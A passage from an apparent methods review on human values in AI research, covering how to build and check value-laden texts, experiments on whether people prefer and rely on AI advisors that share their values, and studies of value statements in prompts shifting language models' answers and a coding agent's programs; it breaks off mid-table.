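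Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o write an opposite for every positive text, reversing the value while keeping the scenario, pronouns and sentence structure. The two sets now shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words. Words such as "safe" and "freely" still appeared in only one set, which is hard to avoid when the texts are about safety. Counting words is an easy way to find a difference in topic, but it won't catch every difference in writing style.

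Desirability is harder to match because most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A researcher can at least describe power as its supporters would, as authority and influence rather than bossing people about. But if the text praises leadership for helping the team, readers will see benevolence. Matching desirability completely may remove the value itself, so it is safer to have pilot readers rate each version's appeal and account for any remaining difference in the analysis.

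A small pilot can't establish that two versions are equally appealing. Maio and colleagues asked 21 people to rate the values used in their first experiment and found no significant difference in importance between the similar, unrelated and opposing pairs. A test like this with 21 people would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about four times in ten. They were right to check again in the main experiment, and again found no significant difference. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then test whether the real one is smaller. Rahman and colleagues did this for their questionnaires, showing with 100 people that three short versions gave scores within half a point of each other.

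Equal argument quality matters most when some replies are crossed. In Park and colleagues' study, the advisor that matched participants on both decision and reason never gave crossed replies, while the other two advisors always did. If crossed replies were less convincing, the fully matched advisor would have had an advantage unrelated to shared values. A language model rated the two types almost equally persuasive (4.00 and 4.06 out of 5), but its average for nearly every dilemma was exactly 4, so its ratings may not have been sensitive enough to detect a difference. Ratings from people would be stronger evidence.

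### Placebo texts

A placebo text matches the value materials in length and format but leaves out the values. If a model performs differently with a value statement than with no statement, the cause could be the value or the 130 extra words in its instructions. Comparing the value statement with the placebo helps separate these explanations.

Liang and colleagues' placebo has 132 words in three bullet points, like their value statements. It describes the coding agent as delighting in evening light, muted colours and "the smell of rain on warm stone". These tastes are irrelevant to programming, but they aren't free of values, because enjoying the senses is close to Schwartz's definition of hedonism and love of birdsong and landscapes is close to universalism.

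The placebo also doesn't control for practical advice. The openness statement includes advice to keep several approaches open, and the conservation statement includes an instruction to stop once a problem is solved. A researcher can't tell whether a difference between agents given these statements comes from their values or from the advice about how long to keep working. A second placebo could contain equally specific advice unrelated to either value, such as how to name files and organise notes.

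Liang and colleagues also had a control that replaced the value statement with a seven-word sentence telling the agent that it had no inherent values. An agent might treat that sentence as an instruction, so a third control could leave it out.

The right placebo depends on what the experiment is meant to isolate. Rahman and colleagues studied the effect of discussing a dilemma with an AI, so their control group read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma in the same interface. The text only restated facts and considerations from the original post. This controlled for the effects of reading AI-written text and believing that an AI wrote it, while leaving out conversation. The text didn't need to be free of values, because both groups read about the same conflict.

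### Why one act can express different values

Readers decide which value an act expresses based partly on what they believe its consequences are. Someone who cares about nature will favour electric cars if they believe the cars are better for the environment, and oppose them if they believe they are worse. Ponizovskiy and colleagues call beliefs that connect a general value with a specific act value-instantiating beliefs.

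In one study, 1,724 people, most of them in the United States, filled in a values questionnaire and then read three stories about a choice. In different versions of each story, the act served a value, went against it, or had no stated connection to it. In one story, the participant could share a ride with a stranger. Past passengers described the driver either as extremely careful or as someone who kept stopping for energy drinks and seemed to have been partying.

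The table shows how much more or less people favoured the act, on a seven-point scale, for each additional point of importance they gave the value.

| Act and value | Act serves the value | Act goes against it | No stated connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring an immigrant (universalism: concern for equality) | +0.46 | −0.32 | +0.30 |
| Sharing a ride (personal security) | +0.22 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
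| Taking a course (conformity to rules) | +0.16 | −0.08 | +0.16 |

In every story, changing the description of the act reversed the relationship between value and attitude. The effects were modest, especially in the story about the course. The hiring story also changed more than one thing. The researchers set the act against universalism by writing that a former employee had accused the applicant of sexual harassment, which could also matter to people who value security or benevolence. The driver story is better controlled, since both versions are about safety.

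The last column suggests that readers can apply a value even when a control text leaves it out. The neutral story about the driver didn't mention danger, yet people who valued security viewed the ride as unfavourably as when the driver seemed reckless, probably because they already believed that riding with strangers is unsafe.

These beliefs also vary between countries. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research in which saving water was a typical example of protecting the environment in Brazil but not in the United Kingdom, where choosing greener transport was typical. Researchers can collect local examples before writing experimental materials. For *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom described situations in which a value was relevant, who was involved and what they did.

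*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* states that, in Schwartz's theory, one act cannot promote opposing values at the same time. These findings may seem to conflict with that claim, but the worked example is compatible with it if each argument relies on a different consequence. Running the factory could protect a river or give someone control over staff, and the reply states which one is the reason.

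### Checking what readers see

A manipulation check tests whether readers see the intended value. Ponizovskiy and colleagues asked participants how just it would be to hire the applicant, how safe the ride would be, and how disciplined and organised it would be to take the course. Five of the six comparisons with the neutral versions came out as intended. The exception was the version in which the applicant had faced discrimination, which was meant to make hiring him seem more just. Participants rated the justice of hiring him at 5.74 out of 7, no higher than the 5.87 for the neutral version. Most participants already thought that hiring a qualified applicant was just, so the rating had little room to rise.

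Park and colleagues did a more detailed check with 42 readers who didn't know the intended answers. The readers identified the recommended option in 98% of cases. They identified the intended value in 92% of ordinary replies and 88% of crossed ones. They had more trouble seeing the difference when two replies recommended the same option for different reasons. On a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons), their average rating for these pairs was 3.02, although a language model had earlier rated all of them 4 or 5.

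The success rates look high partly because readers chose between only two values, so guessing would have been right half the time. Someone who thought a reply about security was about conformity had no way to say so. Offering all ten values would reveal such mistakes.

The number of readers also matters. Park and colleagues gave each reply to about five readers and required at least 85% of their answers to be correct. With exactly five readers, all five must be right. A reply that one reader in five misunderstands would still pass about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and a better reply that only one reader in ten misunderstands would fail about 41% of the time. With 20 or 30 readers per reply, the researcher could more reliably distinguish good replies from those that passed by chance.

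Checks should also separate the value a text is about from whether the text supports it. The annotation guidelines in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024) give the example "I never went to church", which concerns tradition but goes against it. A reader who could only mark tradition as present or absent would give this sentence the same label as one praising church attendance.

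Park and colleagues gave readers the questionnaire about their own values last, so that it wouldn't influence how they read the replies. In a study of value match, the questionnaire has to come first, but giving it in an earlier session serves the same purpose.

### How much readers disagree

People disagree a lot about which values ordinary texts express. In *Whose Values?* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected 32,370 annotations from 1,079 Americans on 5,211 social media posts. After completing a short training and passing a test, annotators rated how strongly each post expressed the nineteen narrower values. When two people rated the same post, their rankings of the values correlated at only .20 on average.

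The real agreement is probably higher than this number. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0, and a small change in one rating can move many values up or down the ranking. If two people each see one value in a post but choose different ones, their correlation is about −.05, even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. If neither sees any values, the correlation can't be calculated and the analysis leaves the post out. Even so, the annotators disagreed considerably. Individual ratings of humility and caring differed from the average of the other annotators' ratings by a mean of 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

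Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators' own priorities. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and personal security, how strongly annotators held the value helped predict how likely they were to see it in a post. This is a problem for experiments on value match, because participants who value achievement may see it in an AI's reply when others don't. Park and colleagues therefore also compared how well readers identified a reply's value when they prioritised that value themselves and when they didn't. They allowed a difference of at most five percentage points.

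Averaging over more readers helps. If two readers' ratings correlate at r, the reliability of the average of k readers is about

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .20, six readers give a reliability of .60 and 16 give .80. If clearer texts raise r to .50, four readers are enough for .80. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it shows why clearer texts can help more than a dozen additional readers.

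### Using a language model to write or label materials

Language models can produce and label thousands of texts cheaply, but they make some mistakes much more often than others. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues gave 21 models 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values, and had each model name the three values that best fitted each text. For the 20 models that reliably gave usable answers, the first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the top three 89.2% of the time.

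About half of the errors (50.9%) were between adjacent values, compared with 24.4% expected by chance given how often each model used each label. Several mistakes went mainly in one direction. The table below gives these mistakes as percentages of the texts for the correct value, and the last column lists ways to make a text clearer.

| Correct value → model's answer | Frequency | Reverse mistake | Possible repair |
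|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism → benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% | Make strangers or all people the ones who benefit |
| Stimulation → hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% | Make the experience new but not comfortable |
| Conformity → security | 16.5% | 1.9% | Remove any danger that the rule prevents |
| Tradition → conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% | Say where the custom comes from, and have nobody enforce it |

Grouping the ten values into four higher-order values raises accuracy to 82.0%, but 55.5% of the original errors remain because they cross from one higher-order value to another, such as security mistaken for power. Together, the models' labels overstated openness to change by about 5 percentage points and understated conservation by 3. A researcher who used these labels to check whether a set of texts was balanced would get a biased answer.

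Individual people matched the same correct answers 78.1% of the time, better than the average model but worse than the best, Gemma-4-26B, at 85.9%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people had a guide with definitions and the models had only the names of the values. The texts may also be unusually easy, because Chetvergov and colleagues kept only those that two other language models had labelled the same way, and those two models agreed on about a third of the texts they both read. Even on these texts, two people labelling the same text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time.

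Studies of whether a model can replace human readers of the social media posts have results that seem to conflict but are compatible. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of .165 with an individual person's, slightly lower than the .201 between two people. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that a language model came closer to the average human rating than a typical individual did on 4,503 of these posts. The model's root-mean-square error, a measure that penalises large mistakes, was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for the individual. A model can predict the average well even if it predicts any one person poorly, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each reader.

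Epstein and colleagues raised the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and individuals' judgments to .294 by fine-tuning the model on 600 posts on which people largely agreed. Adding each person's answers to 25 extra questions raised it to .334. A general label is probably good enough for choosing texts that most readers will understand in the same way. But an experiment on value match depends on which values each participant sees in a text, so researchers should ask the participants themselves.

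A model that mistakes universalism for benevolence when reading may also write about benevolence when asked for universalism. Chetvergov and colleagues didn't test writing. A researcher can guard against this mistake by including definitions in the prompt and having a different model label the results without seeing the intended values. Park and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to write replies and GPT-4.1-mini to check them, although models from the same company may share some mistakes. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write questions and to score the answers. They compared its scores with those of another company's model and three students, and GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other.

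Human readers should still do the final check, without being told which value each text is meant to express. Jin and colleagues' three labellers approved 95% to 99% of 200 training texts, but they already knew the intended value and were judging whether the text fitted it, which is easier than naming the value from a list of ten.

Researchers should also write more materials than they need. Park and colleagues started with 18 dilemmas, 12 of which passed the model's checks, and used eight. The texts that do best in a pilot usually look slightly clearer than they are, because some did well by chance. Testing them on a second group of readers gives a fairer estimate of their clarity, and is essential for any text the researchers have rewritten since the pilot.

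## Do people prefer an AI that shares their values?

People tend to trust an AI more when they think it shares their values. There is less evidence that sharing their values causes this trust, or that it makes people willing to let the AI act for them. An AI can match a person by reaching the decision that the person's values favour or by giving reasons that the person cares about, and it can do one without doing the other. A conversation with an AI can also change which values a person puts first.

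### Five agents and a hostage

In *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021) ran an early experiment on value match with 89 people aged 22 to 32. They ranked each participant's ten values using answers to a version of the PVQ, then built five AI agents for that person. Agent A promoted the participant's top two values, agent B the third and fourth, and so on to agent E, which promoted the bottom two.

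Participants imagined rescuing a hostage from a building. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, so all five were equally informative. Each then added advice that expressed its two values. For example, if a participant's top values were security and self-direction, agent A advised following protocol and handing the kidnapper over to the police, but left the choice of equipment to the participant. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to their own and how much they trusted it.

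The manipulation check failed because participants rated agents B and C as more similar to themselves than agent A, which promoted their top two values. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore stopped comparing the five agents and looked at how similarity ratings were related to trust ratings. Agents rated as more similar tended to get higher trust ratings, with a rank correlation of .46, and perceived similarity accounted for 31% of the variation in trust. When participants chose one agent to take into the building, more than 72% picked the one they had rated highest on similarity and trust.

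The researchers interpret this as an effect of value similarity on trust, but the design can't show that. Each participant rated both, one straight after the other. Someone who liked an agent's advice for any reason could have rated the agent as both similar and trustworthy, or could have trusted it first and then assumed it thought like them. The analysis also pooled all participants' ratings, so people who rate everything high could produce a positive correlation even if nobody distinguished between the agents.

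Mehrotra and colleagues suggest two reasons why the manipulation failed. One is that the scenario made some values more relevant than others. Among participants who found agent B more similar than agent A, agent A had mostly promoted self-direction, universalism and achievement, while agent B had mostly promoted stimulation, benevolence and security. Safety matters more than tolerance in a hostage rescue, even to someone who generally ranks tolerance higher. The other reason is that participants may have seen different values in the advice than the researchers intended. Testing the texts on readers beforehand would have caught this second problem, but avoiding the first requires a scenario in which all the values are relevant.

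Li and Xu later assigned the degree of similarity by showing participants their own profile beside each agent's, and people did prefer the similar agent. The idea that people prefer an AI that shares their values therefore has more support than the hostage experiment alone provides.

### Separating the decision from the reason

An advisor can agree with a person about what to do and disagree about why. Park and colleagues built their experiment around this difference.

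The researchers took 200 everyday dilemmas from MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas with experts' notes on what matters in each. Only 18 met the requirements for a clear conflict between opposing values. Twelve of those passed a language model's check of the replies. Human readers checked 11, and the researchers kept eight.

On the axis between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, two dilemmas set universalism against achievement and two set benevolence against it. On the other axis, two set self-direction against conformity and two set it against security.

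In one dilemma, a pianist's friend Sarah wants the pianist to play unpaid at her charity fundraiser, which clashes with a paid concert. The pianist can play for free or start charging Sarah a fee. The four replies combine the two decisions with the two values:

| Decision | Reason from benevolence | Reason from achievement |
|---|---|---|
| Play for free | Sarah is relying on you, and helping her honours your friendship | Influential people will hear you play, which could help your career |
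| Charge a fee | Being honest now stops resentment from harming the friendship | Asking for payment shows confidence in your skill and builds your reputation |

Participants' answers to the PVQ-21 determined which three of the four replies they read. Someone who ranked benevolence above achievement read replies from these advisors:

- The full-match advisor said to play for free, for Sarah's sake.
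- The decision-only advisor said to play for free, to help the pianist's career.
- The reason-only advisor said to charge a fee, to protect the friendship.

That participant never saw the remaining reply, which was to charge a fee for the sake of reputation. Each advisor kept its role in all eight dilemmas. Participants read the three replies side by side, then chose the advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision.

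### Why the reason-only advisor came first

The 121 participants chose the reason-only advisor 40% of the time, the full-match advisor 31% and the decision-only advisor 29%. The reason-only advisor recommended the option participants' values opposed, yet it led the full-match advisor, which agreed with their values on everything, by 8.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7).

Park and colleagues suggest that people may ask for advice partly to hear an alternative, and that they may welcome one that appeals to what they already care about.

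The more direct comparisons don't support reading this result as a preference for shared reasons over shared decisions. The full-match and decision-only advisors recommended the same option for different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often (a difference of 1.9 points, p = .54), so sharing a reason made no detectable difference on its own. The full-match and reason-only advisors argued from the same value but recommended opposite options, and participants more often chose the reason-only advisor, which disagreed with their decision.

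A simpler explanation is that participants chose an advisor that recommended what they would have done anyway. The researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from two questionnaire scores, each based on only two or three items, and didn't ask participants what they would do. Suppose participants ignored the reasons and always chose an advisor that agreed with their real decision. If the questionnaire predicted that decision 60% of the time, the reason-only advisor would get 40% of the choices, because it was the only one recommending the other option, and the other two advisors would get about 30% each. The actual figures were 40%, 31% and 29%.

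This explanation also fits the check on the materials, in which readers had trouble telling apart two reasons for the same option. A new experiment could test it by asking participants what they would decide before they see any advice, and including the missing fourth reply. If only the decision matters, the two advisors that recommend the less favoured option should get similar shares.

The results are also hard to interpret because 107 of the 121 participants, like most people, ranked self-transcendence above self-enhancement. In four of the eight dilemmas, the reason-only advisor therefore usually recommended the self-interested option for a caring reason. For example, it suggested charging Sarah a fee to protect the friendship. Participants may have liked having a considerate excuse to do what they wanted, or they may have thought that charging was sensible. The other 14 participants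 are too few to show whether people with the opposite priorities would choose differently.

The dilemmas about openness and conservation are a fairer test, since 35% of participants favoured openness. The preference for the reason-only advisor was weaker in these dilemmas.

Argument quality is a less likely explanation. All the reason-only advisor's replies were crossed, and crossing probably made them less convincing if it had any effect.

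An advisor can seem to share a person's values without matching their measured ones. Ninety-five participants explained their overall choice of advisor, and three language models sorted the answers by theme. The most common theme, in 31 answers, was that the advisor matched the participant's own views. Nine of these people had chosen the full-match advisor, 12 the decision-only advisor, and 10 the reason-only advisor, which always recommended against their measured priorities.

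### From asking for advice to handing over a task

Participants next considered six new tasks, such as apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing which job applicants should advance. For each task, they said which advisor they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also decided whether to let an advisor draft replies to five friends who wanted advice, knowing they could edit the drafts. In each case, they could refuse all the advisors. They did not see what the advisors would say about the new situations, but they could look back at the earlier advice.

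The first three columns of the table show how participants divided their choices among the advisors, leaving out refusals. The last column gives refusals as a share of all choices.

| Role | Full match | Decision only | Reason only | No advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, after reading the replies | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not an option |
| Consult on a new task | 38% | 30% | 31% | 12% |
| Draft a message | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
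| Act for the participant | 34% | 35% | 32% | 38% |

Among the 114 people who chose an advisor for at least one new task, preference moved by 12.9 points from the reason-only advisor towards the full-match advisor (p = .001). The reason-only advisor lost its earlier lead, but no advisor had a reliable lead in any of the new roles.

Park and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to an advisor's decisions when the advisor will be deciding for them. However, the reason-only advisor had already lost its lead when participants were only choosing whom to consult, which gives an AI little control. Another difference is that participants could no longer see a recommendation. If they had been choosing whichever advisor recommended what they would have done, the reason-only advisor's lead should disappear without one.

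The rise in refusals is easier to interpret because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks. Refusals were 26 percentage points higher for acting (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). Participants refused to let an advisor act about as often for personal messages (37%) as for decisions affecting other people (40%). The refusal rate for drafting is less comparable because it came from different situations.

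People whose values more clearly favoured one option were also more likely to refuse to let any of the advisors draft for them. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by the average gap between their scores on the two values in each dilemma. The third with the smallest gaps turned down 16% of drafts, and the third with the largest gaps turned down 41%. This was an exploratory analysis of imaginary tasks, but the result goes against the idea that a clear value match is enough to make people delegate.

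### Feeling understood and getting the right result

More generally, people may also judge an AI's decisions separately from its reasons. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire to measure how far users think an AI shares their values, goals and preferences. The researchers collected 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and reduced them to 106 with the help of seven experts. About 600 people then each saw one of six scenarios, such as a household robot at work, and rated the AI on all 106 items.

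A factor analysis, which groups questionnaire items that people answer in similar ways, produced two groups. Value understanding covers whether the AI seems to grasp what matters to the user and why. Value manifestation covers whether its actions and results are what the user wanted. The final questionnaire has eight items for understanding and five for manifestation, and a shorter version has six items in total.

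Hegemann and colleagues describe an assistant that refuses a student's request for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The assistant has its user's rules and earlier decisions, which include refusing similar requests for the sake of consistency. But refusing was the wrong choice in this case, because the user would have put care for the student first.

The researchers checked that the scores respond to behaviour. People either watched a self-driving car make a left turn, carefully or riskily, or read a chat in which an AI travel agent planned a trip either to London, England, or mistakenly to London, Ontario. The careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher than the risky one on manifestation but only 0.24 higher on understanding. For the travel agent, the differences were 0.96 and 0.45.

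The two groups may be less distinct than they look, because all five manifestation items are negative statements, such as rejecting the AI's preferred action, and all eight understanding items are positive. Negative items can group together because people respond to the wording. The first analysis placed only one positive item under manifestation, about being able to influence the AI's decisions, and it fitted so poorly that the researchers dropped it. The experiments with the car and the travel agent suggest that part of the difference is real, but a version with positive and negative items in both groups would be a better test.

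The two scores correspond only loosely to a shared reason and a shared decision, since an AI can understand what someone cares about without arguing from it. In an experiment like the one with three advisors, the questionnaire could still help to show whether participants who chose the reason-only advisor felt that it understood them despite disagreeing or thought that it agreed with them.

Both scores also correlated with trust, at .64 for manifestation and .60 for understanding. A single behaviour can affect all these ratings. A car that makes a dangerous turn will probably seem less trustworthy and less aligned with its passenger's values, even if neither impression causes the other. The correlation in the hostage experiment could have a similar explanation.

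### Trust ratings and actual use

Higher trust doesn't necessarily make people rely on an AI more. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in an experiment on warm and personalised chatbots. Only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance on it, and the relationship was modest (standardised coefficient .21, p = .040). If sharing a person's values makes an AI seem well-meaning but no more competent, it may raise trust ratings without changing how much people rely on the AI.

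*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much people used an AI. In the study, 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts with an AI that suggested up to ten words at a time. Before writing, three of the four groups saw a chart of the AI's supposed values. The chart was based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey, so it didn't use Schwartz's ten values. For one of these groups, the chart also showed the participant's own answers.

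The AI supplied 36% of the text for people who saw no chart, and 24% for people who saw only the AI's values and had not yet answered questions about their own. The average reduction across the three groups was 20%, but only the drop to 24% was statistically significant. The test also counted each person's two texts as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Among people who saw a chart, those whose answers differed more from the AI's used fewer of its words. This could be because people rely more on an AI that shares their values, but the analysis didn't adjust for country. The AI supplied 44% of the text for Indian participants and 18% for Americans, so country could also explain the pattern if the Americans' answers were further from the AI's. Showing people their own answers beside the AI's should have made a mismatch more obvious, but it didn't reduce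 their reliance any further.

Showing participants a chart of an AI's values to create a match with their own is a problem for experiments, because learning that an AI has values may make people use it less, whatever the values are. A comparison group that sees no chart would reveal this effect.

### How a conversation changes the user's values

In a preregistered experiment with 200 adults in the United States, Rahman and colleagues tested whether the AI also influences the user.

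Participants read three real requests for advice. After each one, they wrote their own advice and answered 19 items from the PVQ-RR. For the second request only, 150 of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, 50 with each model. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about it. The models had instructions to help the participant think, without recommending a decision or promoting any value.

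The main outcome was personal focus, the average of openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average of conservation and self-transcendence. After the conversation, personal focus had risen in all three chat groups compared with the group that read the text. The researchers expressed the size of the shift as d:

d = (change in the chat group − change in the reading group) / standard deviation before the chat

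For ChatGPT, the difference was 0.43 points on the questionnaire's six-point scale and the standard deviation was 0.84, so d = 0.43 / 0.84 = 0.51. For Claude, d was 0.46, and for Gemini it was 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, shifts of this size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to between the 64th and the 70th. Rahman and colleagues note that these effects are similar to those of exercises designed to change people's values.

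Most of the shift was in self-enhancement, the importance people give to success and influence, which rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the reading group. Participants' original ratings of self-transcendence, or concern for other people, changed little, and its apparent fall was mainly a result of centring.

By the end of the next task, which involved no AI, the differences between the chat groups and the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08 points, and none was significant. The chat groups had moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The reading group's rise of 0.11 points accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Each difference has a margin of error of about ±0.25 points, so a smaller lasting effect is still possible.

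Discussing a dilemma with an AI had a different effect from reading about it, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the discussion was responsible. People in the chat groups spent about four minutes longer on that stage and wrote messages instead of only reading. Thinking harder about someone's career or independence might make personal interests seem more important even without an AI. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models' tendency to express Western values contributed. They didn't test this, and all their participants lived in the United States. A group that spent the same time discussing the dilemma with another person would help separate these explanations.

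Participants rated all three models favourably. Seven ratings, including trust and likeability, together explained only 7.5% of the variation in how far people shifted, which was not statistically significant. Asking users whether they liked or trusted an AI is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has influenced them.

### Measuring before or after the conversation

Researchers who measure users' values only after a conversation with an AI can mistake the AI's influence for a preference for shared values. Suppose an AI expresses the value of achievement, and talking to it makes its users value achievement more. A survey of those users would find a value match even if they had chosen the AI for its speed or price.

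The timing of the values measurement matters most for people whose priorities are close together. If someone rates benevolence 0.4 points above achievement before a chat, a half-point rise in achievement would reverse the order. An experimenter who measured values after the chat would then label the opposite decision as the one that matched them. The same rise would not change the order for someone who rates benevolence 1.5 points higher. Among the people who chose between the three advisors, about a third had an average gap of less than 1.04 points between competing values, so there could be enough close cases to affect the results.

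A values questionnaire given immediately after participants write advice may explain that advice better than an earlier one would, because the values active during a decision tend to predict it best. It can also show whether the AI changed what participants were weighing up. But it is a poor basis for a lasting profile, such as one that a personal assistant stores and uses for months.

Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the interaction, measuring them without the AI's involvement, or measuring them again later. An experiment on value match can combine these by giving participants one questionnaire in an earlier session, another right after the conversation and a third a week later. It also needs a comparison group that completes the same questionnaires without talking to the AI, because the reading group's scores drifted too.

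The results of these comparisons can depend on how the match is scored. By the last task, people in the chat groups differed less from one another in how strongly they held their priorities than people in the reading group did, but they had not detectably converged on which values they favoured. A distance-based match score could therefore change after a conversation even if a correlation-based score did not.

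## Do values written into a prompt change what a language model does?

A value written into a prompt can change what a language model does. When a prompt names one value, the model's questionnaire answers on the other values shift in roughly the pattern that people show. Short value statements also changed the programs that a coding agent wrote. Those statements also gave practical advice, so the values themselves may not have caused the change. Prompted values can fade during a conversation, and a model that endorses a value doesn't always choose the action that fits it.

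### One named value shifts the others

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested whether a model's answers fall into the same circular pattern as people's. The researchers gave the 57-item PVQ-RR to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and each model answered all the items in one session. It did this 300 times with each of five prompts, at two settings of randomness:

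- The basic prompt gave only the questionnaire's instructions.
- The names prompt added a title and surname to answer as.
- The demographic prompt added an age, gender, occupation and hobby.
- The persona prompt used a short description of a person that the model had written itself.
- The value anchor prompt told the model to answer as someone who holds one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". Its wording came from a different questionnaire.

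The human comparison data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Most prompts reproduced the usual human ranking fairly well, often with rank correlations above .80. GPT-4 with the basic prompt was an exception. Of the nineteen narrower values, it ranked obedience to rules first, whereas people ranked it 16th, and it ranked caring for close others 18th, whereas people ranked it first.

To compare the relations among values, Rozen and colleagues turned each set of correlations into a map, rotated it to fit the human map as closely as possible, and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a perfect fit scores 0. The value anchor prompt scored between 0.10 and 0.23, the basic prompt between 0.42 and 0.92, and the other three between 0.12 and 0.75. The value anchor was usually the best prompt, but GPT-4 did equally well with its own personas at the higher randomness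 setting, and one Gemma model did slightly better with demographic details.

The basic prompt fits poorly partly because of the method. Correlations depend on differences between runs, and three hundred runs of the same prompt differ very little, so the resulting map may mostly reflect noise.

The value anchor works because a model told to emphasise one value also rates that value's neighbours highly and gives lower ratings to values further round the circle. In five of the six models, the ratings fell in roughly a sine wave. A circular map then follows from trigonometry. Suppose a model anchored to value a gives each value i a score of cos(θi − θa), where θ is again a value's angle. If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between the scores for values i and j across all the anchors is

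correlation = cos(θi − θj)

These are the correlations of values spaced round a perfect circle.

To produce a human-like map, the models therefore only had to infer from one value which others go with it. The result is still informative, because each prompt named one value and the model filled in the other eighteen. But the variety in this simulated population came from the researchers' list of anchors, and the models may have learned the pattern from descriptions of Schwartz's theory in their training data.

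### From values to reported behaviour

*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) tested whether a prompted value also affects behaviour. The researchers told seven models to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and defined the value in one sentence. The models then completed the 40-item PVQ and five questionnaires on topics such as helping others, giving to charity and everyday habits.

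The researchers combined the answers into simulated populations. Up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, so one version used the model's answers without a value prompt to represent them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the human map of values, this version averaged .83, and a version that weighted all ten prompts equally averaged .79.

The researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with each reported behaviour in the simulated population, then compared this pattern with the one in studies of people. On average, the two patterns correlated at .78 for a game about sharing money with a charity, .73 for everyday behaviour, .45 for choosing charitable causes and .39 for general helpfulness. For the smallest Llama model, the correlation on helpfulness was close to zero (−.04).

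These "behaviours" are questionnaire answers, such as how often the model helps its neighbours. The model has no neighbours, so a good match shows that it can work out what a person with a given value would report. The comparison also ignores how strongly values predict behaviour. If a value completely determined behaviour in the simulated population but only weakly predicted it in people, the two patterns could still correlate perfectly.

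Models also agreed more with conservative political statements when prompted with conservation or self-enhancement values than when prompted with openness or self-transcendence values. An experimenter who prompts an AI advisor with a value may therefore also give it a political leaning.

Experimenters who want to give an AI a participant's whole profile could show it the participant's completed questionnaire. Yehudai and colleagues tried something similar with questionnaires that a value-prompted model had filled in. The average match with human value–behaviour patterns was .42 with the completed questionnaire alone and .59 with the description of a value. The difference depended heavily on the model. GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well with either, while Qwen3-235B scored .56 with the description and .17 with the questionnaire.

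### A coding agent with a value statement

Liang and colleagues came closer to measuring action by examining the programs that an agent wrote. The agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was told to keep improving a program. Each run had 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes. At the start of each session, the agent read an instruction file that contained a value statement. It then chose the one change that would most advance those values, tested it and saved the new code. The next session began with the saved code and notes but no memory of the conversation.

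The researchers tested the four value statements, the placebo and the no-values control ten times on each of six tasks, for a total of 360 runs. A separate program scored the results on data the agent had never seen.

The main measure was Cliff's delta, which compares every run in one group with every run in another:

delta = (pairs won − pairs lost) / all pairs

Comparing each of ten runs with each of ten others gives 100 pairs. If the openness run scores higher in 80 pairs and lower in 20, delta is +0.60. A delta of +1 means that every run in the first group scored higher than every run in the second, and 0 means that each group had the higher score equally often. The table compares each text with the no-values control, after the researchers put the scores from all six tasks on a common scale.

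| Text | A few of its words | Delta | Pairs won | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | "prefer the bold transformation" | +0.38 | 69% | < .001 |
| Self-enhancement | "beating the standing record" | +0.08 | 54% | .653 |
| Placebo | "the hush of a room after snow" | −0.06 | 47% | .355 |
| Self-transcendence | "the good of everyone the work reaches" | −0.16 | 42% | .043 |
| Conservation | "take the smallest, most-verified step" | −0.27 | 37% | .003 |

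The results for openness and conservation are fairly secure. The result for self-transcendence is weaker because the p values aren't corrected for the number of comparisons. With five comparisons, a common correction requires p to be below .01.

The next table sets the opposing values against each other. A positive delta favours openness in the third column and self-enhancement in the fourth.

| Task | What the program does | Openness v. conservation | Self-enhancement v. self-transcendence |
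|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | Draws a boundary that encloses some fish and avoids others | +1.00 | −0.28 |
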